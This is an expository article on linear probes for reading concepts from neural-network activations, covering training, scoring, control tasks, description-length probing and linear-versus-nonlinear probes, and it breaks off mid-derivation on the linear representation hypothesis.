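# Linear probes for detecting concepts in neural networks, and the limits set by superposition

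## What a linear probe is and how it is trained

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a neural network's internal activations to test whether part of the network represents a particular concept. Training the probe doesn't change the network. If a weighted sum of the activations at one point in a language model is enough to tell French sentences from English ones, then information about the language of the text is present at that point and easy to extract. Researchers use probes to study what networks represent and to flag concepts such as falsehood or harmful intent while a model runs. The term comes from *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), which applied such classifiers to image-recognition networks.

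A network may need to represent far more concepts than any one of its layers has units. It can do this through superposition, in which concepts share units in overlapping patterns. A probe for one concept then picks up traces of the others, and how much harm this does depends on what the probe computes.

### Activations, concepts and directions

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using weights learned in training, and passes a new list to the next layer. Each position in that new list is a neuron, and the number there for a given input is the neuron's activation. For each input, the activations of a layer's d neurons form its activation vector, h.

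Language models split text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and each layer outputs one vector per token. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, the layers add their outputs to a running total called the residual stream, from which later layers take their input. Many probes use this total as input instead of the units inside a layer. The arithmetic of a probe is the same in both cases, and "neuron" can mean one coordinate of either vector.

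The activation vector h of d neurons can be pictured as a point in a d-dimensional space, called the activation space. With two neurons, this space is a plane and the two activations are the point's coordinates. A direction w in the space is also a vector, with one weight for each neuron. The reading of h along w is the dot product w·h, which is the sum of each activation times its weight. Most directions mix the activations of many neurons, but if only one weight is non-zero, the reading depends on a single neuron.

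A concept is a property of the input that a person can name and label, such as "is written in French". A feature is a property that the network encodes, whether or not anybody has a name for it. The two need not coincide. A network could encode "French noun" and "French verb" separately and have no single feature for French. Researchers use these terms loosely. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023), for example, uses "feature" for any interpretable property that most humans would recognise.

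### From labelled inputs to a tested probe

Belinkov (2021) points out in *Probing Classifiers* that the result of a probing experiment depends on the original model, the dataset used to train it, the dataset used to train the probe, the probe itself and the measure of performance.

The researcher first picks a concept and collects labeled inputs, some where the concept is present (positives) and some where it is absent (negatives). The negatives matter as much as the positives. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a probe for "is a politician". If the dataset contains only people's names, the probe cannot distinguish that concept from "is political", which would also cover a phrase like "The Democratic Party". If the dataset sets politicians' names against random words, the probe may well detect people instead. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) looked for a direction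 that separates true statements from false ones, and they dealt with this problem by using templates. One of their datasets consists of sentences of the form "The city of [city] is in [country]", so the true and false examples share their structure and topic.

Next the researcher runs every input through the network with its weights frozen and saves the activations. The main reason to save them is speed, because fitting a probe takes many passes over the data. With one large image network, Alain and Bengio could run about 100 examples per second through the network but read saved activations for about 6,000 per second from disk.

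With a language model, researchers must also choose which token's activations to record. Marks and Tegmark chose by experiment. They ran the model on a true and a false version of a statement, copied activations from one run into the other, one layer and token position at a time, and measured how much the model's true-or-false output changed. One group of influential positions was at the end of the statement, including its closing punctuation mark, so they recorded activations at that mark (at layer 15 in the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2, Meta's language model). When they used the last word instead, the main variation in the activations sometimes reflected the word itself, and statements ending in "China" clustered together whether true or false.

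When a concept applies to a whole passage, the probe can instead use the average or maximum of each neuron's activation over all the tokens. Gurnee and colleagues note that averaging hides whether a neuron responds to French in general or only to French nouns. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) compares using the last token, the maximum and the mean, and keeps whichever gives the highest accuracy on validation data, which are examples set aside for making such choices.

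The researcher then fits the probe on one part of the labelled examples and tests it on the rest. Marks and Tegmark train on a random 80% and, when testing on the same dataset, use the remaining 20%. Separate test examples are essential because a layer may have thousands of neurons and a dataset only a few hundred examples; one of theirs has 354. When neurons outnumber examples, some weighted sum will nearly always separate the two classes perfectly, even if the labels are random, so a perfect score on the training examples is no evidence that the probe works. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) describes five-fold cross-validation, which researchers often use when data are scarce. They split the examples into five parts with similar proportions of positives and negatives, train on four parts and test on the fifth, repeat this until each part has been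 the test set once, and average the results.

Researchers usually train a separate probe for each layer. A probe trained on one layer may fail on the next, because the direction that separates the classes can change between layers. Henry (2026), in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, measured this change for 17 concepts in 29 language models. He took the layers around a peak in the separation between positive and negative examples, and compared the directions at the start and end of that range using the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The average was 0.285, whereas re-estimating the same direction from different data would give about 0.97. The exact figure calls for some caution, because this is the work of one independent researcher who withdrew several claims from its first version, but the advice to fit each layer separately doesn't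 depend on it.

A researcher who trains a probe on each of forty layers and reports the best test score will tend to overstate the probe's performance, because the best score is partly luck. Choosing the layer on validation data and using the test data only for the final evaluation avoids this problem.

### Two ways to find the weights

The probe itself is a short formula. *A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space* (2024) gives the most common version:

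p = σ(w·h + b)

Here w holds one weight per neuron, b is a constant (the bias), and σ is the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The output p estimates the probability that the concept is present. Since σ(0) = 0.5, p exceeds 0.5 exactly when w·h exceeds −b, so classifying inputs at that threshold divides activation space with a flat boundary at right angles to w. To choose among several classes, Alain and Bengio use the same construction with one set of weights per class. When a probe of this form succeeds, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call the property "linearly accessible" in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, but the network may not use it.

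Logistic regression finds w and b by repeatedly adjusting them to reduce the average loss over the training examples. The loss is −log p for a positive example and −log(1 − p) for a negative one. If the probe gives a positive example p = 0.9, the loss is about 0.1; if it gives p = 0.1, the loss is about 2.3. The problem is convex, so any local minimum is also a global minimum, which is not generally true when training deep networks.

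Regularisation adds a penalty on large weights to the training loss, most often the sum of their squares (L2) or of their absolute values (L1). If the classes are perfectly separable and there is no penalty, the loss keeps falling as the weights grow, so training increases them indefinitely. *Probing the Probes* (2025) notes that their direction still converges to the one whose boundary leaves the widest gap between the two classes. A penalty keeps the weights finite and makes the probe less sensitive to the quirks of a few examples. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) uses a fixed L2 penalty of 0.001 for every layer's probe.

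Although training a linear probe is a convex problem, poorly chosen settings can make concepts look much harder to detect than they are. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports two linear baselines on the same collection of datasets. The logistic regression from earlier work reached a median AUC of 0.944 (where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance), while a linear probe fitted with learning rates, batch sizes and penalties meant for much larger probes reached only 0.814.

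The other method needs no search at all. Average the activation vectors of the positives to get μ⁺, average those of the negatives to get μ⁻, and subtract:

w = μ⁺ − μ⁻

This is the mean-difference probe, which Marks and Tegmark call a mass-mean probe. It still needs a threshold, which can be the midpoint between the two classes' average scores, as in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026). Another option is to keep w fixed and fit only b by logistic regression.

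Suppose a layer has two neurons, and the positives have mean activations (1.5, 0.5) and the negatives (0.5, 1.5). The difference between the means is w = (1, −1), so the probe subtracts the second activation from the first. The positive mean scores 1.5 − 0.5 = 1, the negative mean scores −1, and the midpoint, 0, becomes the threshold. A new input with activations (1.2, 0.9) scores 1.2 − 0.9 = 0.3, which is only just positive, with σ(0.3) ≈ 0.57. An input with activations (3.2, 2.9) also scores 0.3, because raising both activations equally doesn't change the difference between them.

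The two methods can agree on data this tidy. They give different directions when another property also varies in the data and its direction overlaps with the concept's, as Marks and Tegmark describe in general terms. Suppose the concept adds (1, 0) to the activations when present, and an unrelated property adds either nothing or (1.2, 1.6), equally often among positives and negatives. The unrelated property cancels out of the subtraction, so the mean difference is (1, 0), the vector that the concept adds. This direction fails as a detector because a negative input with the unrelated property scores 1.2, while a positive input without it scores 1. The direction (0.8, −0.6) gives the unrelated property 0.8 × 1.2 − 0.6 × 1.6 = 0 and every positive input 0.8, so a threshold of 0.4 separates positives from negatives without error. Unregularised logistic regression ends up at this second direction.

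The probe direction, which is used to read a concept, can differ from the storage direction, which is what the concept adds to the activations. Other active concepts also affect the reading, and logistic regression reduces this interference by tilting the probe direction away from the storage direction. Multiplying the mean difference by the inverse of the covariance matrix, a table of how the neurons vary together within each class, tilts it in a similar way. The result is linear discriminant analysis, a classification method that the statistician Ronald Fisher published in 1936. Marks and Tegmark apply this correction only when the test data come from the same distribution as the training data, since a tilt that cancels the interference in one dataset may be wrong for another.

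In their experiments, the mean difference did somewhat worse than logistic regression on the smallest LLaMA-2 model and about as well on the larger ones. They also added each probe's direction to the activations to make the model treat false statements as true, and subtracted it to make the model treat true statements as false. The mean difference had the larger effect in seven of eight conditions, as expected if it lies closer to the direction the model uses to store truth. However, they tested only one family of models, on short factual statements.

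### Scoring a probe

Accuracy, the share of test inputs that the probe classifies correctly, has two weaknesses as a measure of performance. It depends on the choice of threshold, and it can be misleadingly high when one class is rare. If one message in a hundred is in French, a probe that labels every message as not French is 99% accurate.

AUC, also written AUROC, does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive input scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. For example, if four positives score 1.4, 0.9, 0.3 and −0.2, and four negatives score 0.1, −0.5, −0.8 and −1.3, a probe with its threshold at 0 gets one positive and one negative wrong, for an accuracy of 75%. The positive scores higher in fifteen of the sixteen possible pairs (the exception is −0.2 against 0.1), so the AUC is 15/16, or about 0.94. If every score rises by 1, as might happen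 when the test texts differ a little from the training texts, three of the four negatives land above the threshold and accuracy drops to 62.5%. The AUC stays at 0.94 because the order of the scores has not changed. A high AUC with a mediocre accuracy therefore often indicates a misplaced threshold rather than a bad direction. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) sets its threshold on out-of-fold scores, which are scores for examples the probe did not see during fitting.

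The most important measure of a detector is how much it catches at a tolerable number of false alarms, and neither number gives this. Recall is the share of positives that the probe flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of negatives that it flags by mistake. Lowering the threshold can raise both and never lowers either. One can therefore compare detectors by their recall at a fixed false-positive rate. In the example above, a threshold that lets through no negatives catches three of the four positives, for a recall of 75%. Accepting one false alarm among the four negatives raises recall to 100%.

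When a concept is rare, the acceptable false-positive rate can be very low. Suppose a probe screens a million messages, of which 100 contain the concept. With a false-positive rate of 1% and a recall of 90%, it flags 90 messages that contain the concept and about 10,000 that don't. Its precision, the share of flagged messages that contain the concept, is below 1%. This probe can still have an excellent AUC, because AUC averages over all thresholds, including the many that nobody would use. Gurnee and colleagues use another compromise, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall at one threshold and falls towards zero if either does.

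### The first probes on image networks

Probing is slightly older than its name. Belinkov traces it to two 2015 studies, one by Köhn and one by Gupta and colleagues, which trained classifiers on word embeddings (fixed vectors that represent words) to predict grammatical and semantic properties. Alain and Bengio later introduced the name and the idea of placing a classifier at every layer of a deep network to see how the representation changes from layer to layer.

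Alain and Bengio began from a puzzle in information theory. A layer computes its output from the layer before it, so no layer can contain more information about the right answer than the raw input does. If the input is a photograph of the savannah, all the information about whether it shows a lion is already in the pixels. Later layers can lose some of that information, but they can also rearrange it into a form that the network's final step, a linear classifier, can use. Alain and Bengio therefore proposed to measure how well a linear classifier would do working directly from each layer.

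Their smallest network had two convolutional layers (which scan an image for local patterns) and two ordinary ones, and it learned to recognise handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. They put probes before and after almost every operation and recorded the error on test images. Even before training, the random layers cut the error from 8% to 2%. After ten passes through the training data, the error fell from each probe to the next, except for one small kink. They also probed two much larger networks, ResNet-50 and Inception v3, which sort photographs into 1,000 categories. In ResNet-50, the probes' error on validation images fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block. Some layers of Inception v3 have over 400,000 activations, so each probe received a random 1,000 of them. The error again fell almost continuously from the first layers to the last.

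Alain and Bengio concluded that linear separability rises with depth. The rise comes from training, which adjusts every layer to suit the linear classifier at the end. When they fed artificial data that a linear classifier could separate perfectly into an untrained 32-layer network, the random layers scrambled the data and the probes' error climbed towards 50%, the level of a coin toss. Their probes predicted the same categories that the networks had learned to predict. For a concept that is not the network's output, there is less reason to expect the last layer to be the best place to look. Henry found an average of 2.2 separate peaks of separation per concept across the layers of a language model.

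They also used probes to find faults in training. They deliberately built a network that was too deep, with 128 layers of 128 neurons each, and ordinary training could not get it to work on the digits. One repair was a skip connection, a shortcut that carried the input past the first half of the layers straight to the middle. This made the network trainable and lowered its error, but probes along the first half revealed a problem that the error did not show. The weights there were not zero, yet no useful signal was passing through, even after longer training, so the network was in effect working without half of its layers.

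## Why the probe is kept linear

A probe can also be a small neural network trained on the same saved activations and labels, and this often scores a little higher than a weighted sum. The usual choice is a multilayer perceptron (MLP). In its simplest form, an MLP computes several weighted sums of the activations, replaces every negative result with zero (an operation called ReLU) and takes a weighted sum of the resulting values. Researchers learn more about the layer from a plain weighted sum's success than from an MLP's, which is the main reason to prefer the weighted sum.

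### What a stronger probe would measure

A network might read a very short film review and represent it in a layer of two neurons, a and b. Neuron a is 1 if the adjective is "good" and 0 if it is "bad". Neuron b is 1 if "not" comes before the adjective and 0 otherwise. The concept "favourable review" is present in "good" (a = 1, b = 0) and "not bad" (0, 1), and absent in "bad" (0, 0) and "not good" (1, 1).

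No linear probe can detect this concept. With weights w₁ and w₂ on features a and b, the two favourable reviews score w₁ and w₂, and the two unfavourable ones score 0 and w₁ + w₂. Both pairs have the same total, so no threshold can separate the favourable reviews from the unfavourable ones. The AUC is exactly 0.5 whatever the weights. An MLP can classify all four reviews correctly with two hidden units, because ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a) equals 1 for the favourable reviews and 0 for the others.

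The MLP's perfect score reveals little about the layer, because the probe itself combined the two words to produce the classification. It could get the same score from any layer that encodes both words, including the first layer of a language model, which does little more than look words up.

The input determines whether a concept is present, and most layers preserve enough of the input to determine it too. A flexible probe with enough labelled examples can therefore learn to compute the concept itself. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) argues that a sufficiently expressive probe can learn any task from a layer that preserves its input without loss. Such a probe would succeed at nearly every layer, whether or not the network had computed the concept by then. A linear probe computes only a weighted sum, so if it succeeds on new inputs, most of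 the computation needed to detect the concept must have happened before the probe.

The last step is the most open to doubt. Although a weighted sum of two activations computes very little, one of several thousand can combine many weak signals, none of which is the concept itself. The argument therefore needs support from baselines.

A second reason for linear probes is that the next layer also begins with weighted sums (in a transformer, after a step that rescales the vector). If a concept is linearly accessible, a single neuron in the next layer can detect it in its first operation. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel et al., 2020) credits a version of this argument to Saphra and Lopez: a simple probe may reveal whether information is structured so that later parts of a system can easily use it. Even if the next layer could use the concept, it may not do so.

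### Whether a layer can add information

Pimentel and colleagues nevertheless argue against the preference for simple probes. They measure what a representation R reveals about a label T, such as a word's part of speech, by the mutual information between them:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the entropy of the label T, the average number of bits needed to specify it. H(T | R) is the average number still needed once the representation R is known. The difference, H(T) − H(T | R), is the information R carries about T. The data-processing inequality, a standard result in information theory, formalizes Alain and Bengio's starting point that no calculation on R can increase this information.

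Pimentel and colleagues apply the inequality to the language model BERT. Its vectors cannot carry more information about T than the sentence does. If no two sentences produce the same vectors, one could in principle recover the sentence from its vectors, so the vectors carry exactly as much information about T as the sentence. The same holds for any network that keeps its inputs distinct. They call the assumption that no two sentences share the same vectors mild, since two sentences are very unlikely to produce exactly the same real numbers. They ignore rounding, which seems harmless for single sentences because a vector of 1,000 sixteen-bit numbers has room for 16,000 bits, and thirty words from a vocabulary of 100,000 need only about 500.

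If the argument in "Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure" is right, the question "does this layer contain the concept?" is nearly trivial, because the answer is yes at every layer whenever the input contains the concept. The paper concludes that researchers should use the strongest probe they can train. A probe's expected cross-entropy loss is never lower than H(T | R), the uncertainty about the concept label T that remains once the layer's representation R is known. A better probe comes closer to this bound, so it gives a better estimate of how much information the layer has about the concept. On this view, there is no difference between a layer that encodes the concept and a probe that has learned the task.

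This argument means that a high probe score is not a discovery that the information is present, but probing is still useful because the inequality ignores how difficult a calculation is. Suppose that a later layer computes one neuron, c = |a − b|, from the two neurons of the film review. If all four reviews are equally common, a and b together carry one bit about the verdict, and c carries the same bit. Yet the AUC of the best linear probe rises from 0.5 to 1. A researcher who wants to know where the network computes the verdict needs a measure that reflects this difference.

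Experiments by Pimentel and colleagues support the same conclusion. In eleven languages, they compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector regardless of the sentence. In theory, BERT's vector for a word in context should carry at least as much information about the word's part of speech as fastText's. They trained 50 MLPs for each estimate and kept the best, yet BERT came out ahead in only five languages. In English it led by 4.4% of the label's entropy, and in Turkish it trailed by 4.2%. They attribute BERT's apparent deficits to the difficulty of learning the necessary functions from limited data. Even probes chosen for their strength were therefore partly measuring how hard the information was to extract. Pimentel and colleagues accept that ease of extraction is worth studying and call for a rigorous definition of it, but do not attempt one.

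### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang proposed a way to check how much of a score is due to the probe. They trained probes on the first contextual layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018, to predict which of 45 part-of-speech tags each word should have. They then made a control task by giving every word in the vocabulary a random tag, drawn with the same frequencies as the real ones. Each word kept its tag everywhere it occurred, in both training and test sentences. The random tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can do well on the control task only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

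| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Linear, squeezed through 10 numbers | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large MLP gained a tenth of a point on the real task and more than twenty points on the random one. Its small advantage on the real task is therefore weak evidence that ELMo stores parts of speech in a form that a linear probe misses. The lower rows show that the probes had far more capacity than they needed, since ten intermediate numbers were nearly enough to predict the real tags. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, is the most common way to restrain an MLP, but it didn't reliably improve selectivity.

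Hewitt and Liang also found that the MLP was better than the linear probe at telling adjectives from nouns, but often labelled singular names ending in "s", such as "Environmental Systems Co.", as plural. They suggest that it combined separate signs of plurality and of being a name, which the linear probe could do less easily. Pimentel and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from these errors, arguing that an even stronger probe would be the remedy because the MLP was more accurate overall.

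Larger probes did better on a harder task, in which the probe was given a word and had to find the word it depends on in the sentence's grammatical tree. A bilinear probe, the closest counterpart to a linear one when the input is a pair of words, reached 89.0%, and an MLP with two hidden layers reached 93.9%. Selectivity was low for both, at 6.6 and 1.9 respectively. Hewitt and Liang conclude that a bilinear function cannot extract some of ELMo's information about syntax, and that a researcher may reasonably choose an MLP in such a case.

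Pimentel and colleagues point out a problem with choosing probes by selectivity. A lookup table would be the ideal solution to the control task, so this criterion favours probes that are bad at memorising, even though memorised facts about words are part of knowing a language. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that works by prompting the language model scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests ranked it as the most selective. The paper attributes this conflict to the assumption that a layer cannot hold the information that solves a random task, which is false for a layer that makes words easy to recognise.

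Hewitt and Liang found that a linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second contextual layer than on the first (96.6% against 97.2%) but more selective (31.4 against 26.0). They suggest that word identity is harder to read from the second layer. Control accuracy thus depends on the layer as well as the probe, so selectivity is a fair way to compare two probes on one layer but is less reliable for comparing layers.

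The random labels also have to match the shortcut the researcher suspects. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes on hidden states from a model's written reasoning to predict whether copying a state into another run would succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control gave all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffled the real labels among the states at each position. All 50 probes reported in the main text had a higher AUC than their shuffled-label controls, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other, so position can't explain all of their success.

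### Charging the probe for its complexity

With control tasks, the researcher chooses a probe and then checks whether it was too strong. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) instead makes the probe's complexity part of the score. In its setup, Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, which she wants to send to Bob in as few bits as possible. If they share a probe that gives the correct label a probability of p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits, which is about 0.15 bits at p = 0.9 and 1 bit at p = 0.5. But Bob doesn't have the trained probe, so the total must also include the bits needed to convey it to him. This total is the description length of the labels given the activations.

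"Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length" calculates in two ways how many bits Alice needs to send the labels to Bob, who already has the representations. With the variational code, the total includes the bits for the probe's weights, and a weight takes fewer bits if its exact value matters little. With the online code, Alice never sends the weights. She sends the first 0.1% of the labels at log₂ K bits each, as if all K classes were equally likely. She and Bob then train identical probes on those labels, and she uses the probe's predictions to encode the next batch, which brings the total sent to 0.2%. They retrain on everything sent so far, and the batches roughly double until Bob has all the labels. If the concept is easy to extract, the probe learns it from the first few batches and the remaining labels take few bits to send.

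Voita and Titov repeated the part-of-speech experiment with an MLP that had two hidden layers of 1,000 units. On ELMo's context-free word vectors, accuracy was higher for the random tags (96.3%) than for the real ones (93.7%), but the real tags had the shorter description length, at 163 kilobits against 267 under the variational code. On the first contextual layer, the real tags took 85 kilobits and the random ones 470, whereas a code that ignores the activations would need about 5,100. The variational method also prunes units the probe doesn't need. On that layer, it kept 55 and 35 units in the two hidden layers for the real tags, and 272 and 260 for the random ones. Voita and Titov also tried ten probe designs on the word vectors. Accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight of them, but description length was shorter for the real tags in all ten.

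Description length comes close to the definition of ease of extraction that Pimentel and colleagues asked for. It also explains why smaller probes and smaller training sets had helped earlier researchers, since both indirectly limit the effort it measures. A linear probe is a cruder version of the same idea, because it caps complexity in advance instead of penalizing it.

Description length still depends on the type of probe and the training procedure, which Alice and Bob must agree on beforehand. The online code takes ten training runs instead of one. It outputs a number of bits, so a researcher who wants a detector or a direction still has to fit a probe.

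### Why linear probes need baselines too

Linear probes can memorise too, as the 71.2% in the table shows. With 45 tags and ELMo's 1,024 activations, the linear probe has about 46,000 weights, which were enough to memorise a good part of a random vocabulary.

The capacity of a two-class linear probe follows from counting equations. Take d + 1 examples with activation vectors hᵢ and give each an arbitrary label yᵢ, either 1 or −1. A probe that outputs exactly the right label for each must satisfy

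w·hᵢ + b = yᵢ for i = 1, …, d + 1

There are as many equations as unknowns, which are the d weights and the bias b. The equations have a solution whenever the points are in general position, which here means that no single hyperplane (a flat surface with one dimension fewer than the space) contains them all. In a plane, a straight line can separate any labelling of three points that are not on one line. A fourth point can make this impossible, as in the film review example. A linear probe on a layer of 4,096 neurons can fit 4,097 random labels perfectly if the points are in general position, and it can often fit more. Thomas Cover proved in 1965 that a hyperplane can separate half of all possible labellings of 2(d + 1) points in general position.

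Testing on held-out examples reveals memorisation only if the memorised items don't recur in those examples. Hewitt and Liang measured the 71.2% accuracy on held-out sentences, but many words in those sentences also appeared in the training set. To rule out memorisation, a researcher would have to test the probe on words kept out of the training set altogether.

Another check is to shuffle the labels across all examples, retrain the probe and confirm that its held-out score falls to chance. If it doesn't, something is leaking from the training set into the test set, such as duplicated texts. The check can't establish much more than that. Random labels contain no rule to learn, so even a probe powerful enough to solve the whole problem by itself would score at chance. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) trained a probe on activations from a model's written reasoning to predict the model's final answer.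 The same probe trained on random labels scored 28.24%, no better than chance. This result doesn't support the paper's conclusion that the real probe reads out information instead of doing extra computation.

A better check on the probe's own computation is to train the same probe on the raw input. *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) did this for CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, and measured how well probes could recover spatial relations from its internal vector for the text. Near the input, an MLP scored much higher than a linear probe, reaching up to 0.214 on the paper's scale at layer 2. But the same MLP scored 0.218 when given only a list of the words in the text, without CLIP, so the early layers had added nothing that this probe could use. At the last layer, the linear probe scored 0.066 and the MLP 0.086, which suggests that CLIP had lost the relation from that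 vector rather than stored it in a non-linear form. A linear probe on the word list scored 0.359, higher than all of these results.

An untrained network with random weights is a stricter baseline, because random layers already make many properties linearly readable. Alain and Bengio saw this with handwritten digits. The same thing happens in the film review example if a and b pass through many neurons with random weights and a ReLU. The four reviews become four points in a high-dimensional space, almost certainly in general position, so a linear probe can fit any labelling of them, including the correct one. In a language model, random layers also mix in information from neighbouring words.

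Hewitt and Liang ran ELMo's word vectors through an untrained network and fitted a linear probe for parts of speech. The probe reached 96.3% accuracy, compared with 97.2% on the first trained layer and 96.6% on the second. Training therefore added only 0.3 points at the second layer, so its 96.6% is less impressive than it would look without the baseline.

In Voita and Titov's comparison, how much a probe gains from trained layers over random ones depends on the concept. They kept ELMo's trained word vectors, replaced the weights above them with random ones, and used MLP probes on a different dataset. For parts of speech, accuracy was 91.3% from the word vectors alone, 95.7% from the first random layer and 97.8% from the first trained layer, so random mixing accounts for about two thirds of the improvement. When the task was to name the type of a phrase, the figures were 75.9%, 77.6% and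 86.4%, and most of the improvement came from training. Description length separated trained from random layers more clearly, except when the task was to decide whether two phrases refer to the same thing. On that task, the variational code was slightly shorter for the second random layer than for the second trained one.

A random baseline is even more important for stronger probes. Barez and colleagues describe 2025 work by Sutter and colleagues in which a sufficiently complex mapping could match even a randomly initialised network to whatever causal model the researcher chose. Barez and colleagues recommend comparing probes with ones trained on random representations, reporting control tasks, and using the least expressive probe unless there is a reason for a stronger one.

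### What a linear probe can miss

A linear probe's failures are harder to interpret than its successes. The next layer begins with weighted sums, but it then applies a non-linear step, and the layer after that can add up the results. A network could therefore compute the film review's verdict from a and b within two layers, even though a linear probe found nothing. A linear probe can also miss concepts that overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes two rarely active features in a single dimension that a decoder with a ReLU reads much better than any linear decoder. These cases make it seem arbitrary to limit a probe to one weighted sum.

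Keeping the probe linear is partly a convention, and the best defence of it is that success is more informative than failure. With the right baselines, a linear probe that succeeds is good evidence that the concept is easy to extract, but a failure could mean that the concept is missing, stored in a non-linear form or split across tokens. Barez and colleagues therefore list "the accuracy is low, so the property is not encoded" as an inappropriate use of probing. How much this limitation matters in practice depends on how often a non-linear probe finds something that a linear one misses.

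Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, tested this for harmful prompts. Their polynomial probe starts from a linear probe and adds products of the activations of two neurons, then of up to five. Products are enough to solve the film review example, since a + b − 2ab equals 1 for the favourable reviews and 0 for the others. The researchers compared the polynomial probe with a linear probe and an MLP on four language models, using the average activation over all the tokens of a prompt. The table gives the F1 score on the test set as a percentage.

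| Language model | Linear | MLP | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 88.03 | 88.49 | 88.86 |
| Qwen3 (30B) | 85.53 | 85.48 | 85.57 |
| gpt-oss (20B) | 86.70 | 87.86 | 88.05 |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 83.24 | 83.77 | 84.48 |

On the test set, the polynomial probe leads the linear one by 0.04 to 1.35 points. Moving from validation to test data changes the scores far more. The linear probes scored between 95 and 98 on validation prompts, which came from the same collection as the training prompts, and lost 10 to 12 points on the test set. On Qwen3, the polynomial probe led by 1.85 points in validation, but nearly all of that lead disappeared on the test set. But these figures are averages, and for certain categories of harmful prompt, on some models, Oldfield and colleagues report accuracy improvements of up to 10% over the linear probe.

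*Reasoning Theater* reports a far bigger gap. Its main probe predicted the model's final answer with 87.98% accuracy, and a linear probe on the same layer managed only 31.85%. The main probe was an attention probe, which *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) writes as

score = softmax(Aθ_q)ᵀ Aθ_v

Each row of A is the activation vector of one token. The product Aθ_v gives a linear reading for each token, Aθ_q gives each token a relevance score, and the softmax turns those scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The result is a weighted average of the linear readings, and the non-linear part affects only the weights.

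Suppose one token in a hundred gives a reading of 5 and the others give 0. The plain average is 0.05, which noise could hide, but an attention probe that puts nearly all its weight on the right token gets close to 5. The gap in *Reasoning Theater* may therefore mean that the answer is linearly readable at a few tokens whose position varies, so it is weak evidence that the model stores the answer in a non-linear form. The paper also used the same training settings for both probes, which may not have suited the linear one. Applying a linear probe to each token, with its own training settings, would help distinguish these explanations.

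The choice of probe may matter less when researchers want to know how a representation changes from layer to layer. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) tried non-linear probes in preliminary experiments on whether models track direction and orientation. These probes were more accurate overall than linear ones but led to the same conclusions. In one vision-language model, both kinds of probe showed accuracy rising up to layer 20 and then declining.

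The argument about interpretation matters much less to someone building a detector. As long as the probe catches a harmful request, it makes little difference whether the network or the probe did the computation that identified it as harmful. The main criteria are performance on new data and the compute required. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, where a harmful passage may be a small part of a very long input. Attention probes raised too many false alarms on long inputs, so the researchers replaced the softmax with a maximum, which selects the highest-scoring token instead of averaging. This worked better on long inputs than applying an MLP to every token and averaging the results. Robust performance also required varied training data, and none of the probes did much to stop attackers who adapted to them. The non-linear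 probes varied more with their random starting weights, so the researchers trained many copies and chose among them using validation data. A linear probe trained by logistic regression largely avoids that step because its training problem is convex.

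## Whether networks store concepts as directions

Linear probes often do nearly as well as stronger ones. One explanation is the linear representation hypothesis, which says that networks store each concept as its own direction in activation space. Under this hypothesis, when a concept is present, the layer's activations include a multiple of its direction. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) traces the idea to 2013 work on word embeddings by Mikolov and colleagues. In such embeddings, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen".

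### Representation and accessibility

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, point out that the hypothesis combines two claims that researchers often treat as one. Linear representation is a claim about how a layer stores concepts. If an input gives m concepts the values z₁, …, z_m, the activation vector is

h = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + z_m a_m = Az

The vector aᵢ is the direction in which the network stores concept i, and these vectors are the columns of the matrix A. A concept's value can be 1 for present or 0 for absent, or it can vary by degree, as with how positive a review is.

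Linear accessibility is a claim about reading. Concept i is linearly accessible to within an error ε if some probe direction bᵢ satisfies |bᵢ·h − zᵢ| < ε on every input of interest, which for Garg and colleagues usually means every input with at most k active concepts. Putting the formula for h into the reading gives

bᵢ·h = zᵢ(bᵢ·aᵢ) + Σ_{j≠i} z_j(bᵢ·a_j)

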